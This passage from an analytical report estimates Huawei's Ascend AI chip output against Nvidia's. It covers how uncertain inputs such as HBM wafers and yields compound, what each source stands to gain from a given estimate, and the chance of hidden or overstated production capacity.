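Huawei has mostly kept its launch dates so far, but these are easier to keep than production targets because a few thousand chips are enough for a launch. It launched a card with the 950PR in March 2026, within the year it had promised, but Tom's Hardware reported that full-scale shipments would start only in the second half of the year. The card also had less memory than Huawei had announced for the chip. Huawei has until the end of December 2026 to launch the 950DT and the full 8,192-chip system. It has moved the first version of its next chip, the 960, from late 2027 to early 2027.

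### How small errors multiply

An estimate of Ascend output from HBM wafers multiplies several uncertain numbers:

950DTs = wafers × dies per wafer × HBM yield ÷ 8 × Huawei's share ÷ 4 × packaging yield

Each chip has 4 stacks of 8 DRAM dies. The next table assumes 550 dies per wafer and a full year of production. The ranges are illustrative, and none is especially wide.

| | Low | Middle | High |
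|---|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers a month | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| HBM yield | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Huawei's share of the stacks | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Packages that work | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 950DTs a year | 350,000 | 870,000 | 1.8 million |

Each input varies by at most a factor of two, but the result varies by a factor of five in the worst case, where every error points the same way. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the likely range would be more like 500,000 to 1.2 million.

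They probably aren't fully independent. If CXMT struggles with its yield, it has less reason to start more wafers, and Huawei's packaging partners get less practice. Two inputs from the same research firm may also share a mistake. The realistic range therefore lies between these two.

Misunderstanding what a number measures can cause a larger error than any of these ranges. The Standard reported a yield of 20 to 30% for CXMT's HBM3E. If that figure covers only stacking, and 35% of the DRAM dies pass their own tests, the middle estimate drops from 870,000 chips to about 300,000. That is below the low case, even with all other inputs at their middle values.

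Another common mistake is to treat a year-end rate as the yearly average. A factory that reaches 30,000 wafers a month only in December has made far fewer than 360,000 wafers that year.

### Which conclusions survive

These uncertainties are too small to close the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's model, which counts only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output is about 100 times Huawei's in 2028, and more than 20 times even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges. With Huawei's other sources of memory included, the 2026 gap is about 26 times. If Huawei's real output that year were twice Epoch AI's estimate and Nvidia's were half, Nvidia would still make more than six times as much.

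McGuire tests his own conclusion in a similar way. He calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. This fits his other figures. A hundred times his high figure for 2025 is 80 million chips, which is 20 times his high case for 2027. He puts that case at 2% of Nvidia's output, so 80 million chips would come to about 40%.

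Nvidia's side of the comparison is also better known. Epoch AI bases its Nvidia sales estimates on reported revenue, and Nvidia has disclosed more about its chip sales than other designers have. Some errors cancel in a ratio. If Epoch AI assumed too many DRAM dies per wafer for both companies, both output figures would be too high, but the ratio between them would hardly change.

Estimated dates are much less reliable. Epoch AI expects the main limit on Huawei to start shifting from HBM supply to the speed of its chips by 2028. That depends on when CXMT's HBM production catches up, and SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM wafer output to grow about 1.8-fold during 2028. At that rate, a fivefold increase would take 2.7 years, so the range of errors in the table above could move the end of the HBM shortage by more than a year in either direction. Better yields or a faster switch to other memory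 could move the date further. By comparison, a hundredfold gap would still be 20-fold after a fivefold error.

### Who benefits from which number

Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so it benefits when Huawei looks strong. Its report put the number of Huawei chips for 2024 at 200,000 to 450,000, fewer than the 507,000 that SemiAnalysis estimates. But Nvidia drew an exaggerated conclusion from these counts, writing that Huawei had the flexibility to "satisfy global AI chip demand" without mentioning how much slower Huawei's chips were. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, estimates that American production in 2025 and 2026 will be equivalent to more than 60 million Huawei 910Cs. Two million Ascends over those years would be about 3% of that.

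Huawei has reasons to look both strong and weak. Customers are more likely to adopt its chips if they expect a steady supply, but impressive production figures could bring tighter controls, and naming its suppliers could expose them to sanctions. In a letter, the House Select Committee on China says that Huawei is quick to call the 910C a real rival to Nvidia's chips. But the committee also cites a Reuters headline in which Huawei's chief executive says that the United States exaggerates the company's achievements.

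US officials gave a low estimate when they were defending existing controls and a high one when the administration was relaxing them. Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) cites reporting that the H200 decision stemmed from a belief that Huawei already offered comparable systems. The timing doesn't prove that anyone chose the estimates to fit the policy. Kessler warned Congress not to take comfort from his low figure, and he had little reason to give that warning if he only wanted to show that the controls were working.

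Supporters of controls benefit when Huawei looks dependent on foreign parts and unable to catch up. McGuire helped design the controls, and Moolenaar wants to keep them. But McGuire tested assumptions that favour Huawei, so his main conclusion doesn't depend on choosing low numbers.

SemiAnalysis openly argues for tighter export controls and sells the models behind its estimates. It has a strong reason to be accurate because clients invest based on its numbers, but striking conclusions also attract subscribers. Much of its evidence is behind a paywall, so outsiders can't check it. Epoch AI publishes its Huawei model and inputs, so readers can see how changing an assumption affects the results. However, some of those inputs come from SemiAnalysis, and publishing them doesn't make them more reliable.

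CXMT sold shares to the public in July 2026, and news of progress on HBM could have raised their price. But the company also had a reason not to mention HBM, because doing so might attract US sanctions. That its prospectus leaves out HBM is therefore weak evidence about its plans. The revenue in its accounts is much better evidence about what it has sold.

### Hidden and exaggerated capacity

Huawei has hidden supplies before, including a stock of TSMC dies. Its links with Chinese factories are also hard to trace. Tom's Hardware reports that about 90% of the memory made by JHICC, a smaller DRAM maker with 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, goes to Huawei.

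Hidden logic capacity could matter more than hidden HBM capacity. At the yields assumed in the previous section, a secret fab starting about 4,600 wafers a month could make enough 950PR dies to double Huawei's 2026 computing power. The chips could use ordinary low-power memory, if Huawei could get enough of it. Doubling it with 950DTs instead would take about 38,000 HBM wafers a month, nearly all of JHICC's capacity, and JHICC has only been testing HBM. A secret stockpile of foreign HBM is more plausible than a secret HBM factory on that scale.

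Rising prices are evidence against a large hidden supply. The price of the 950PR rose from roughly 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September. Extra chips on the open market should have slowed that rise, though Huawei or the government could be keeping some for their own use.

The estimates could just as plausibly be exaggerated. Local governments want investment, companies want subsidies and customers, and reporters often treat a planned factory as already running. XMC's HBM line and SMIC's incomplete lines could easily be counted as capacity before they produce anything. Huawei's figure of 750,000 950PR chips is a production target rather than a count of deliveries.

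If hidden factories doubled Huawei's output in 2026, Nvidia would still make about 13 times as much computing power as Huawei. If Huawei instead made only half of its planned 950PRs and none of the 950DTs with Chinese HBM, Nvidia would make about 40 times as much.
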